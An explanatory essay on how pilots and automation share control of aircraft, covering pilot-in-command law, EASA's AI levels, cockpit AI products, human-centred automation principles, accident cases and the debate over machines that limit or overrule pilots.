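# Pilots' control and rights when AI assistants enter the cockpit

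## How pilots and machines share control of an aircraft

Cockpit automation is equipment that does part of a pilot's work, from holding a heading to landing the aircraft. Autopilots are more than a century old, and a computer steers a modern airliner for most of the flight. In the past few years companies have also started to offer assistants that recognise speech, search manuals, compare options, talk to air traffic controllers and, in some cases, fly the aircraft. The more ambitious ones are called electronic copilots because they take over some of a second pilot's work.

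Aviation law still gives one person, the pilot in command, final authority over the flight and responsibility for how it goes. Pilots, manufacturers and regulators disagree about what should happen to that authority as AI assistants improve. Some want the pilot to always have the final say. Others would let the machine limit or overrule a pilot who is about to crash, because people have died from errors that software could have stopped. Still others want to treat the machine as a member of the crew, with its own duties and a share in the decisions.

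Much of the dispute depends on how crews and their computers already divide the work, and one routine instruction illustrates most of that division.

### One instruction, from the controller to the elevator

Suppose a controller radios an airliner approaching its destination, "Descend to 5,000 feet." The captain and first officer both hear the instruction, but for the descent their ranks matter less than their roles, which they usually swap from one flight to the next. The pilot flying controls the flight path, either by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches, cross-checks, and handles the systems and the radio. The pilot monitoring therefore repeats the instruction back, and the controller listens for mistakes.

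The pilot flying then turns a knob on the panel below the windscreen until its window shows 5,000, and the pilot monitoring confirms the figure aloud. On most airliners, the aircraft doesn't start descending until the pilot flying also chooses how it will descend.

A mode is a state of the automation that determines what it controls and how it responds to an input, and airliners have several modes for descending. In vertical-speed mode, the autopilot holds the rate of descent the pilot selects. In what Airbus calls open descent, the engines go to idle and the autopilot adjusts the angle of the nose to hold the airspeed, so the rate of descent varies. In a managed descent, the autopilot follows a path from the flight management system, a computer that stores the route and the aircraft's weight and performance, and calculates when to start down and how steeply. If the pilot has selected 5,000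 feet but the route has a point that aircraft must cross at 7,000 feet or higher, an Airbus in managed descent levels off at 7,000 feet until it has passed the point, while one in open descent continues straight to 5,000 feet.

A row of abbreviations along the top of the main flight display shows which mode is active. Pilots can easily misread this row or forget to check it. On the Airbus A320, one knob sets either a descent angle or a vertical speed, depending on which mode the pilot last selected. At 140 knots, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees brings the aircraft down at roughly 800 feet a minute. In vertical-speed mode, the same two digits can mean 3,300 feet a minute. The autopilot also changes modes by itself. As the aircraft nears a target altitude, such as 5,000 feet, it switches to a mode that captures the altitude and then to another that holds it.

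To begin a descent, the autopilot calculates how far the nose should drop. On older aircraft, a motor then pulls the same cables that run from the pilot's control column. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the autopilot sends an electrical signal to flight-control computers, which command hydraulic actuators to tilt the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. The nose then drops and the aircraft starts to descend.

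In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers interpret the pilot's inputs even when the autopilot is off, as CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* notes. An Airbus pilot who pushes the sidestick forward is requesting a manoeuvre, and the computers calculate the elevator movement that will produce it. Because every request passes through software, engineers can also program the computers to resist or refuse inputs that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, a feature called envelope protection.

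During this descent, the crew heard an instruction, accepted it, set a number, picked a mode and kept watch, while computers did the rest. The new assistants are aimed at those few human steps.

### What it means to keep watch

Keeping watch is harder than it looks. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the usual account of what it demands in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next.

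In the descent to 5,000 feet, a pilot at the first level has seen the altitude, the rate of descent and the active mode. A pilot at the second level understands that the aircraft will ignore the 7,000-foot restriction in this mode. A pilot at the third level realizes, while there is still time to act, that the aircraft will therefore cross the point too low in about two minutes. Each level depends on the one before, so a pilot who missed the mode display will probably also mispredict what the aircraft will do, and may feel no doubt about the prediction.

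An assistant could draw the pilot's attention to the mode, explain it, or simply announce that the aircraft will be too low at the next waypoint. The announcement is the most useful in the moment, but it gives the pilot a conclusion without the observations behind it, so the pilot has less to check it against if the assistant is wrong.

### Who is in charge in law

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for civil aviation, sets the worldwide baseline in *Rules of the Air*, the second annex to its founding treaty. The operator of an aircraft (or the owner, in private flying) designates a pilot-in-command, who has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft" while in command. That pilot is responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not," which includes when the first officer or the autopilot is flying.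 The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats the final-authority sentence for EU airspace.

A pilot's authority includes the power to break rules. The ICAO text allows the pilot-in-command to depart from the rules of the air when safety makes it absolutely necessary. In the United States, the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for, and the final authority over, the operation of the aircraft. It allows the pilot to deviate from the rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency demands. The aviation administrator may ask for a written report afterwards. For example, if a required descent to 5,000 feet would put the aircraft on a collision course, the captain can stay high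 and explain the decision later.

These provisions give the pilot power over rules but not over equipment. A captain may be legally entitled to pull harder than the flight-control software permits, but the software will still limit how far the elevator moves. Because a pilot can have final legal authority without full control of the aircraft, the wording of the law settles less of the dispute than it first seems to.

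The law also does not easily accommodate machines as crew members. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives an airline captain full control, "without limitation," over the other crew members and their duties. ICAO defines a flight crew member as a licensed crew member with duties essential to the operation of the aircraft. Because software holds no licence, an electronic copilot that does everything a first officer does would still be equipment under ICAO's definition, and the captain would command it as equipment rather than as a member of the crew.

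### Two ways of sorting the machines

The word "automated" is too broad for comparing a tool that searches manuals with a machine that lands the aircraft. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. During a descent, radar and radio gather information, and a computer analyses it to predict the aircraft's height at the next waypoint. Choosing the descent mode is a decision, and moving the elevator is an action.

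A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The three researchers used a ten-step scale for decisions. At step one, the human does everything. From steps two to four, the machine offers a full set of options, then a narrower set, then a single suggestion. At step five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step six it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. At step ten it decides everything and ignores the human. An ordinary autopilot automates nearly all of the action but almost none of the decision-making. This has been normal in airliners for decades, so a complaint that "the computer is flying" does not by itself describe anything new.

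The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) described its four-level scale for artificial intelligence in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. At Level 0, the system gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

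The agency's concept paper of March 2024 divides these levels further, using the same four functions. Level 1A covers support for gathering or analysing information, and 1B covers support for decisions. At 2A the system carries out actions directed by the user, who can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B the system takes some decisions in relative independence, shares its picture of the situation with the user, and can renegotiate who does what during the flight. The paper's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that converses in ordinary language in an aircraft with a reduced crew. At 3A a person can override the system only where safety requires it, after an alert, and at 3B there is no person to override it. The 2024 paper gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue that extends the guidance to Level 3, where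 the human may be remote or absent.

EASA's scheme classifies only systems that contain a machine-learning model, meaning software that derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. (The 2026 issue widens the range of techniques.) An aircraft can therefore be highly automated and have no EASA level. Each system's level is fixed and reflects the most it can do, regardless of what it is doing at a given moment.

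There is also a tension between authority and accountability in EASA's paper. It lists the user's authority as full up to Level 2A and only partial at 2B, yet it says the user at Level 2 "consistently remains accountable for the operations" and treats accountability as unchanged from current practice. EASA uses "authority" to mean the ability to decide without the other party's approval. This is narrower than the meaning in the rules of the air, so partial authority does not flatly contradict a captain's final authority. But a pilot at 2B would give up some decision-making power while remaining fully accountable. EASA expects to revisit accountability only at Level 3.

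### The products of 2026

Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counted more than a dozen companies at work on AI products for cockpits, some of them already on sale for small aircraft. Applying EASA's criteria to what the makers describe gives roughly this:

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-search assistant | Machine | Partly machine | Pilot | Pilot | 1A, or 1B if it recommends a procedure |
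| Decision aid (FOR-DEC AI) | Shared | Mostly machine | Pilot, helped by a comparison of options | Pilot | 1B |
| Merlin Pilot, as demonstrated | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, pilot authorises | Machine | 2A |
| Conventional automatic landing | Machine | Machine | Pilot | Machine | None; 2A for a machine-learning version |

Document search is a modest use of AI in the cockpit, because a tool that finds the right page of a manual leaves everything else to the crew. Airbus signed an agreement in May 2026 with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* gives documentation and pilot assistance as the first applications. "Pilot assistance" could mean only document search or much more.

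FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, shares its name with a decision drill that airlines teach (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the software organises operational information, compares options and points out uncertainty, and that it was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in an EASA competition in September. The company says, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." That is correct under EASA's criteria, but the criteria are generous. A system can show the pilot only some of the available options and still count as 1B, with the pilot's authority listed as full. For example, a crew given a list of three diversion airports may never consider a fourth.

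Merlin Labs, of Boston, has the most ambitious product of the group. Its system, the Merlin Pilot, flies a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. On a 2026 demonstration flight over Rhode Island that CNN described, the software picked up instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered over the radio in a synthetic voice. The test pilot said "Authorize," and the aircraft began to turn. It later flew the approach to touchdown in a slight crosswind. This arrangement is step five on the ten-step scale, approval before action. CNN did not report whether the radio reply also waited for the pilot's approval. This matters because a crew accepts an instruction by repeating it back. If the system replies first, the controller will believe the instruction has been accepted before the pilot has authorised it.

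It is easy to overstate how close this technology is to service. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in August that, by Merlin's account, New Zealand's regulator had settled how the company must prove its AI safe. The milestone covers the software for talking to controllers. *Merlin Labs Wins New Zealand Approval for AI Flight System Certification Path* (Van der Merwe, 2026) made clear that the regulator accepted a plan and did not certify the technology. Merlin's technology chief, Tim Burns, told Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights* (2026) that the limit on larger aircraft is certification and trust, not technology. This distinction offers little reassurance, because certification largely tests whether the technology works well enough.

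Merlin intends to go beyond 2A. Its chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that the company aims to put AI "alongside human pilots," and that pilotless passenger flights are far off. A slide deck by Trank (2024), from Merlin's presentation to New Zealand's aviation authority, gives the goal as flight with a reduced crew "and eventually autonomously." These statements can both be true if they refer to different dates. In EASA's terms, a reduced crew with a collaborating machine is 2B, and autonomous flight is Level 3.

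How much a system controls has little to do with how new its technology is, as automatic landing shows. For decades, airliners have used conventional software to land themselves in fog after the crew has chosen the runway and set up the approach. EASA's scale does not apply to that software, but it would apply to a machine-learning version that chose between landing and going around. The agency uses such a system as its example of level 2A, provided the pilot can still reject the choice. Emergency systems for small aircraft control more than either of these because they also choose the airport.

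### What a pilot has at stake

Pilots' most obvious interest is having the authority to refuse, stop or reverse what the machine does in time for it to matter. Their unions frame this in terms of the people in the cockpit. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents over 79,000 American and Canadian pilots, told CNN that nothing on an airline flight will ever matter more for safety than having two pilots who are rested and well trained. His members' jobs depend on that being true, so his claim needs evidence beyond his word, though that doesn't mean he is wrong.

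Pilots cannot use their authority well without information. ICAO's rules require the pilot-in-command to become familiar, before a flight, with all available information appropriate to it, which seems hard to do for an AI assistant whose limits nobody has explained. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses if nobody can understand or trace their inputs and decisions. EASA's 2024 paper asks for less than full transparency. Users should get relevant, understandable information in the right amount and at the right moment, while engineers and accident investigators get details of the system's inner workings.

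Pilots also have an interest in privacy, which conflicts with some of their other interests. An assistant that responds to speech needs a microphone that picks up the crew's voices. The 2024 paper also recommends that systems record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. The same recording could clear a pilot whom the machine misled, or give an employer a record of how that pilot talks and works. Respondents to an EASA survey of aviation professionals named data protection and privacy among the risks, along with liability, security and the limits of what AI can do, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. About two-thirds had reservations.

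Concerns about liability reflect a broader principle that anyone held responsible for an outcome should have had a real chance to change it. EASA's conference paper acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the role a design gives the human is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. A captain who has four seconds to catch an error in a system that has been right a thousand times is formally in the loop but has little real chance to intervene.

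Pilots' last interest is in work that maintains their skills. They stay good at hand-flying, working out a descent and following a busy radio frequency by doing these things, and they get less practice at any task a machine takes over. Pilots' livelihoods depend on these skills, but passengers also have an interest in pilots keeping them. EASA's Level 2 depends on the pilot being able to intervene in any action the system takes, so the pilot must still be able to do the work themselves.

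## The case for leaving final authority with the pilot

Most people who want pilots to keep the final say accept automation, and many want more of it. They argue that whoever is responsible for a flight must be able to control it, and that someone with the power to act must be present when something happens that no designer planned for. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, turned this view into design principles while working at NASA.

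American accident rates had held level or fallen during ten years of highly automated two-pilot airliners, and Charles Billings didn't think automation had made flying more dangerous. But he worried about a newer kind of accident, in which a crew lost track of what the automation was doing or relied on a device that had stopped working.

### Billings's principles

Billings argued that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for safety. By command he meant real power over the aircraft, and he called automation that took this power away potentially "insubordinate." Some equipment of the time already did so. Certain electronic engine controllers cut an engine back to idle when they detected that it was spinning too fast, whether or not the other engines were running, and the crew couldn't disable this feature. A pilot who had already lost the other engines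 might prefer to keep the last one running long enough to reach a runway, even if that ruined it.

A pilot must also be involved in order to command, which means having real work to do. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way to Los Angeles when one of its right-hand engines lost power. The autopilot held the left wing down to compensate, but in that mode it couldn't use the rudder, and its corrections hid how close the aircraft was to going out of control. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled right and dived. He didn't regain control until 9,500 feet. Billings thought the crew had become too detached from the details of what the machine was doing, and he wanted designers to give pilots meaningful tasks throughout a flight.

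Pilots need information to stay involved. On many airliners the thrust levers move when the automatic throttle changes engine power, so a pilot can feel the change. On the Airbus A320 the levers stay still, and the pilot has to read the change from the instruments. Billings wanted further study of whether the missing cue mattered, though he didn't call the design a mistake and noted that the airlines flying the A320 seemed unconcerned. He also warned that too much information could be as dangerous as too little.

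Pilots must be able to monitor the automation, including whether it is working at all. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted, so its wings could not produce enough lift at low speed. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board. The crew had not used the checklist that would have caught the error, and the takeoff warning system wasn't functioning. Such a system is silent both when it has failed and when it detects no problem, so pilots can't tell from the silence whether it is working.

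Automation must be predictable too, or pilots won't recognise when it departs from normal. At Bangalore in 1990 an A320 crashed short of the runway, killing more than 90 people, although its automation was working as designed. The aircraft was in open descent, with its engines at idle. The captain at the controls had switched off his flight director, a display that shows where to point the nose, but the check captain's was still on. With either one on, the automatic throttle stayed in idle mode. The aircraft slowed to 25 knots below normal approach speed, and the engines didn't have time to regain power.

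Billings also wanted machines to monitor pilots, because people fail unpredictably as well. Ground-proximity warning systems alert a crew that is about to fly into terrain but leave the escape manoeuvre to the crew. After airlines began introducing them in 1975, crashes into terrain fell sharply in countries that required the systems. Billings thought flight management computers could similarly catch pilots' data-entry errors.

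To monitor each other, pilots and software need information about each other's intent. Software cannot tell whether a pilot left a switch alone on purpose or forgot it. Intent is hardest to follow in an emergency, when the crew abandons the plan it loaded into the computer. In one study that Billings cites, handling an in-flight emergency led to a further problem about a third of the time.

These principles are hard to meet with AI. Billings thought decision-making systems should probably not adapt in service, because a system that changes is harder to predict. He also expected pilots to have much more trouble spotting a machine's poor decision than a misbehaving component. He proposed that before changing the flight plan, the computer show the pilot the consequences and wait for active consent. The test pilot who says "Authorize" to Merlin's system gives this kind of consent. But Billings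 admitted that nobody knew how to stop consent from becoming perfunctory, and this seems more worrying now than it did then. A pilot asked to approve every turn may soon do so without checking.

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, draws on Billings and tells designers to automate where it supports the user, not simply because the technology is available. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, extends this approach to AI. He accepts that machines may become collaborators, provided that people keep the leading role and make the final decision. He mostly states this condition without arguing for it, so the justification has to come from elsewhere.

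### Why responsibility might require authority

The usual justification has four premises:

1. The pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the flight.
2. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could have done something about it.
3. A pilot who cannot stop or reverse what a machine does lacks control over that part of the flight.
4. Nobody else can take on the responsibility for that part.

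If all four are true, the pilot must be able to override the machine.

The first premise comes from the rules of the air. The second is a claim about fairness that the law doesn't always follow, since strict liability can make people pay for harm they couldn't prevent. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, including knowledge and a real opportunity to act. The third premise is mostly right, but control comes in degrees. A captain who can't switch off an engine controller in flight may still be able to refuse to fly an aircraft that has one.

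The claim that only the pilot can take responsibility is the easiest to deny. Software can't go to prison or lose a licence, but its manufacturer can pay damages and an airline can lose its permission to fly. If a machine's refusal of a pilot's command led to deaths, a court could hold the manufacturer responsible. The argument therefore shows only that the same party should hold authority and responsibility, not that this party should be the pilot.

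Defenders of the stronger conclusion need to explain why the pilot is the best person to hold both. They can point out that the pilot is on board, with current information and their own life at stake, while the manufacturer made its choices years earlier. They can also say that pilots cope with events the manufacturer never imagined. Billings opposed taking away a pilot's power to exceed normal operating limits "without truly compelling reasons," so even he allowed exceptions. To show why pilots need that power, he cited a crew that had to bank a wide-body airliner steeply to avoid a collision.

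### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what control means when a machine does much of the work. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions:

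- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted both conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help a stranger may recognise the reason to help but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process that leads to an action, so the machine has to respond to reasons too.

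Suppose an electronic copilot turns an airliner north, away from thunderstorms. Even if the flight is safe, whether the turn satisfies the tracking condition also depends on what the copilot would have done in other circumstances, such as whether it would have turned south if the storms had been to the north. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A copilot trained on past flights might likewise have learned that aircraft on this route usually turn north on summer afternoons, in which case it would seem competent until the storms were somewhere else.

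The copilot must also respond to human reasons. If a passenger is having a heart attack and the nearest suitable hospital is to the south, the captain may have good reason to accept a rougher ride. A copilot that handled the weather perfectly but could not take account of the passenger would fail the tracking condition.

Now suppose the northern route leaves the aircraft short of fuel. If the captain approved the turn knowing how the copilot calculates reserves, responsibility traces to the captain. If the copilot turned without approval, responsibility might trace to the captain's earlier decision to rely on it, much as a drunk driver's responsibility traces to the decision to drink. The two philosophers think pilots have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do. But pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If the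 designers made that check impossible, or didn't properly understand their own system, responsibility may trace to them.

This account supports pilot authority less than it first appears to. Under it, a system can be under meaningful human control without always following the operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or legislators. A machine that refused a pilot's command could therefore, in principle, satisfy both conditions. The account also implies that a captain who can press "accept" but has no way to judge the new route doesn't have meaningful control over it.

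### Events that nobody planned for

Billings thought people had three abilities in the cockpit that computers lacked: picking out signals from noise, reasoning under uncertainty, and forming abstract concepts. One of his examples was a United Airlines DC-10 that lost all three hydraulic systems in 1989 when its tail engine failed catastrophically. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The crash landing killed 111 of the 296 people on board. Investigators concluded from simulator studies that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully.

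The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had help from the automation but also had reason to question it. In November 2010, minutes after the Airbus A380 left Singapore with 469 people on board, a turbine disc burst in one engine, and fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic lines. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed dozens of fault messages with procedures attached, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, two of them there for a check flight.

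The automated alerts showed the crew what had failed, and the flight-control computers kept working with the surfaces that remained. But some procedures called for moving fuel through pipes and valves that the crew suspected were damaged, and the pilots chose not to follow them. The landing-distance software initially produced no result for so many simultaneous failures. After the crew removed inputs that applied only to a wet runway, it calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. They landed at Singapore without injuries.

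In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all thrust. The crew had about three and a half minutes, enough time for only part of the checklist, which was designed for a failure at a much higher altitude. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit early, which helped keep the flight computers powered. He judged that he couldn't reach a runway and landed in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The flight-control software let him hold the nose up without stalling, although it also reduced the effect of his last commands to raise it.

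Qantas 32 is better evidence for pilot authority than Flight 1549, because the crew could decline a procedure and had good reason to. The pilots of Flight 1549 had to make a judgement but didn't have to overrule the automation, and software that calculated gliding distance might have made the same decision sooner. In later simulator tests, some pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway, but a pilot who waited 35 seconds, to allow for a realistic delay, did not. It's also easy to cite only flights on which the crew did well. On the China Airlines 747, the crew's response to losing one of four engines led to a dive of more than 30,000 feet.

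The argument from unforeseen events also depends on what machines can do, which changes over time. Billings wrote in 1991 that computers could not match human flexibility and might never do so. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, told CNN that newer AI-assisted systems are designed to handle a wider range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation, though he said the industry had a long way to go. If these systems succeed, the argument from unforeseen events will weaken, but the argument from responsibility will not be affected.

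### What the pilots' union wants

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) mostly states its position as a minimum number of pilots. It wants two pilots in an airliner's cockpit throughout every flight, according to *RCO Update*, an article published by the union (Francis, 2025). ALPA promises to oppose smaller crews "in all forms, in all venues, and under whatever name they're branded." That includes extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot rests during cruise while the other is alone at the controls. When Airbus presents these operations as a remedy for fatigue, the union replies that other countries should improve their rest rules.

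The union's president, Jason Ambrosi, goes further, saying that "no level of automation can match the training, experience, and judgment" of a professional crew (ALPA, 2025). He has called the autopilot on commercial flights "simply a tool" (Ambrosi, 2024) and, in a speech, called plans to replace pilots with automation "insane" (ALPA, 2024). Union members have since re-elected him, and AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In* reports that the union will keep opposing single-pilot airline flights.

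ALPA does want more technology in the cockpit. Ambrosi (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, asked Congress to require equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, shows them on cockpit displays and gives spoken alerts. When an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the airliner's existing system had given its preliminary warning only about 19 seconds before impact. The equipment Ambrosi wants would give pilots more information and leave the flying to them, as Billings would have wanted.

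Keeping two pilots and keeping final authority are different demands, though. ALPA would object to a lone pilot even if that pilot had final authority and could switch off every automated system, while an aircraft that could refuse its pilots' commands would still meet the union's minimum if it carried two of them. Ambrosi's claim about "no level of automation" is also a prediction about all future machines, so evidence from today's cockpits can't establish it. The union makes a stronger argument when it cites EASA's conclusion that nobody can yet sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew flights are as safe as current ones.

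### The 80 per cent figure

The obvious objection is that pilots make mistakes. Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that "eighty percent of accidents in aviation are still caused by human error," but the article gives no source for the number. Similar figures have circulated for decades. The psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann wrote in 2000 that human error was implicated in 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents. In 2007 William Rankin of Boeing attributed about 80 per cent of airplane accidents to human error, but he included errors by air traffic controllers and mechanics.

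An error can also contribute to an accident without being its only cause. At Detroit the crew missed a checklist and the warning system failed. Completing the checklist or having a working warning system might have saved the flight. Calling that accident "human error" is accurate but leaves out the warning system's failure.

The figure's larger flaw is that it counts only accidents. If a crew notices a fault, deals with it and lands normally, the flight never enters the total. In 2019 Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA made a rough estimate of what the figure omits. They started from an earlier finding that pilots manage aircraft malfunctions on about 20 per cent of normal flights, which is nearly 49 million of the roughly 244 million airline flights over ten years. The usual figure would attribute 80 per cent of the 388 accidents in that period, or about 310, to human error. By this estimate,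 pilots managed a malfunction roughly 157,000 times for every accident attributed to human error.

That ratio shows why removing pilots wouldn't remove 80 per cent of accidents. A machine in their place would have to handle the same malfunctions, and it would make some errors of its own. We can't calculate from the ratio how many accidents pilots prevented, though, because most malfunctions are minor and many would have been harmless anyway.

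George concluded only that reducing human error would be "a pretty useful way to spend our time," which is a more modest claim than his statistic. Ground-proximity warnings have reduced human error for decades while leaving the final decision to the pilot. To justify taking that decision away, a vendor would have to show that its machine prevents more accidents than it causes or fails to prevent when acting in the pilot's place, and accident reports alone are not enough to make that comparison.

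## The case for machines that limit or overrule the pilot

Airline passengers can't choose their pilots or take over from them. A captain's authority differs from a driver's authority over their own car, because most of the people it puts at risk have no say in how the captain uses it. The usual reason for giving anyone that much power over strangers is to keep the strangers safe. If pilots' discretion predictably kills passengers in some situations, and a machine could reliably prevent those deaths, the passengers' claim to safety seems stronger than the pilot's claim to discretion. This argument can hold even if pilots are good at their jobs, as long as a machine would do better in those situations.

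Pilots sometimes have only seconds to act. When two airliners are about to collide, equipment called TCAS tells each crew to climb or descend. International standards expect pilots to respond within five seconds, or half that if the command reverses, according to AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*. The article also cites an unnamed study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly, though it promotes related equipment, so the figure deserves some caution. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told a Russian crew to climb while a controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a cargo aircraft whose crew was following its own TCAS command to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Airbus has since introduced an autopilot function that flies the TCAS manoeuvre, although the crew can disconnect it.

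Sometimes no pilot is awake to decide. In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, and its pilots didn't answer controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed. According to The Air Current, fighter pilots who intercepted the jet saw what looked like frost on its windshields. A machine that took over that aircraft would not have overruled anyone's judgement. Many airliners can already overrule a pilot who is awake, which is harder to justify.

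### Hard limits and soft limits

Suppose the pilot of an Airbus A320 sees a ridge ahead and pulls the sidestick all the way back. On an older aircraft, pulling too hard could tilt the wings so steeply into the oncoming air that they stalled and lost much of their lift. The A320's envelope protection works like this:

1. Sensors measure the airspeed, the bank, the load on the wings and the angle at which they meet the air, called the angle of attack.
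2. Computers normally treat a backward pull as a request for more load, which curves the flight path upwards.
3. As the angle of attack nears a stall, the computers start treating the pull as a request for a particular angle of attack. Pulling fully back now requests the highest angle the software permits, which is just short of a stall.
4. If the angle keeps rising, the automatic throttle applies full power.
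5. When the pilot lets go, the nose drops to a safer angle.

A hard limit is one the pilot can't push through. The best argument for it is that a frightened pilot can get nearly all the lift the wings can produce without having to find the edge of a stall.

The A320 also limits the bank to 67 degrees and, when the flaps are up, the load to 2.5 g, or two and a half times the aircraft's weight. In a level turn, the load in g is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. This comes to about 2.5 at 67 degrees, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit anyway.

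Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners have soft limits. If the pilot of a 777 banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by turning it harder. Pulling back also takes more and more force as the aircraft nears a stall. Garmin, an American avionics company, sells a similar feature for light aircraft. The pilot can overpower it or switch it off with a button, but if it stays active for long, the autopilot levels the aircraft.

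The two manufacturers make different assumptions about who is likely to make mistakes. Hard limits make sense if a pilot under stress is more likely to misjudge the limits of safe flight than the engineers who measured them. Soft limits allow for the possibility that engineers may fail to foresee a situation in which exceeding those limits is the least bad choice.

The China Airlines 747 that dived in 1985 is a good test of these assumptions. The recovery subjected the aircraft to about 5 g, roughly twice its design limit, and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. A 2.5 g limit would have made the recovery longer and perhaps fatal, which is why this accident is the best evidence for soft limits. However, a hard limit on bank would also have resisted the roll that started the dive, so the accident might never have happened to an aircraft with hard limits.

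Both designs depend on their sensors. Faulty data made a Qantas A330 pitch down in 2008. On the Boeing 737 MAX, faulty data triggered a system that led to two fatal crashes, even though pilots had the means to stop it. Airbus's computers compare several sensors and remove some protections when the readings disagree, so a crew can lose those protections in an emergency where it might need them.

Accident statistics don't settle whether hard or soft limits are better. Airbus reports that airliners with envelope protection have had far fewer loss-of-control accidents than the previous generation. But the newer group includes the Boeing 777 and 787 as well as Airbuses, so the comparison can't separate the effects of hard limits from those of soft ones, or fully separate either from other improvements in newer aircraft.

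### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost track of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes account for 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force's research laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent these crashes.

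The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. It compares this path with a stored terrain map, adding a margin for errors in both. The system takes over only when the path is about to touch this margin. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

The system has no time to ask the pilot's permission. Popular Science describes two incidents over Nevada in which pilots had lost consciousness and the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. It doesn't give the speeds, but an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots would lose 2,600 feet in a little over four seconds. A 5 g pull-up would use about 1,600 of those feet, leaving less than two seconds before the pull-up must start. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up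 and helped recover the aircraft.

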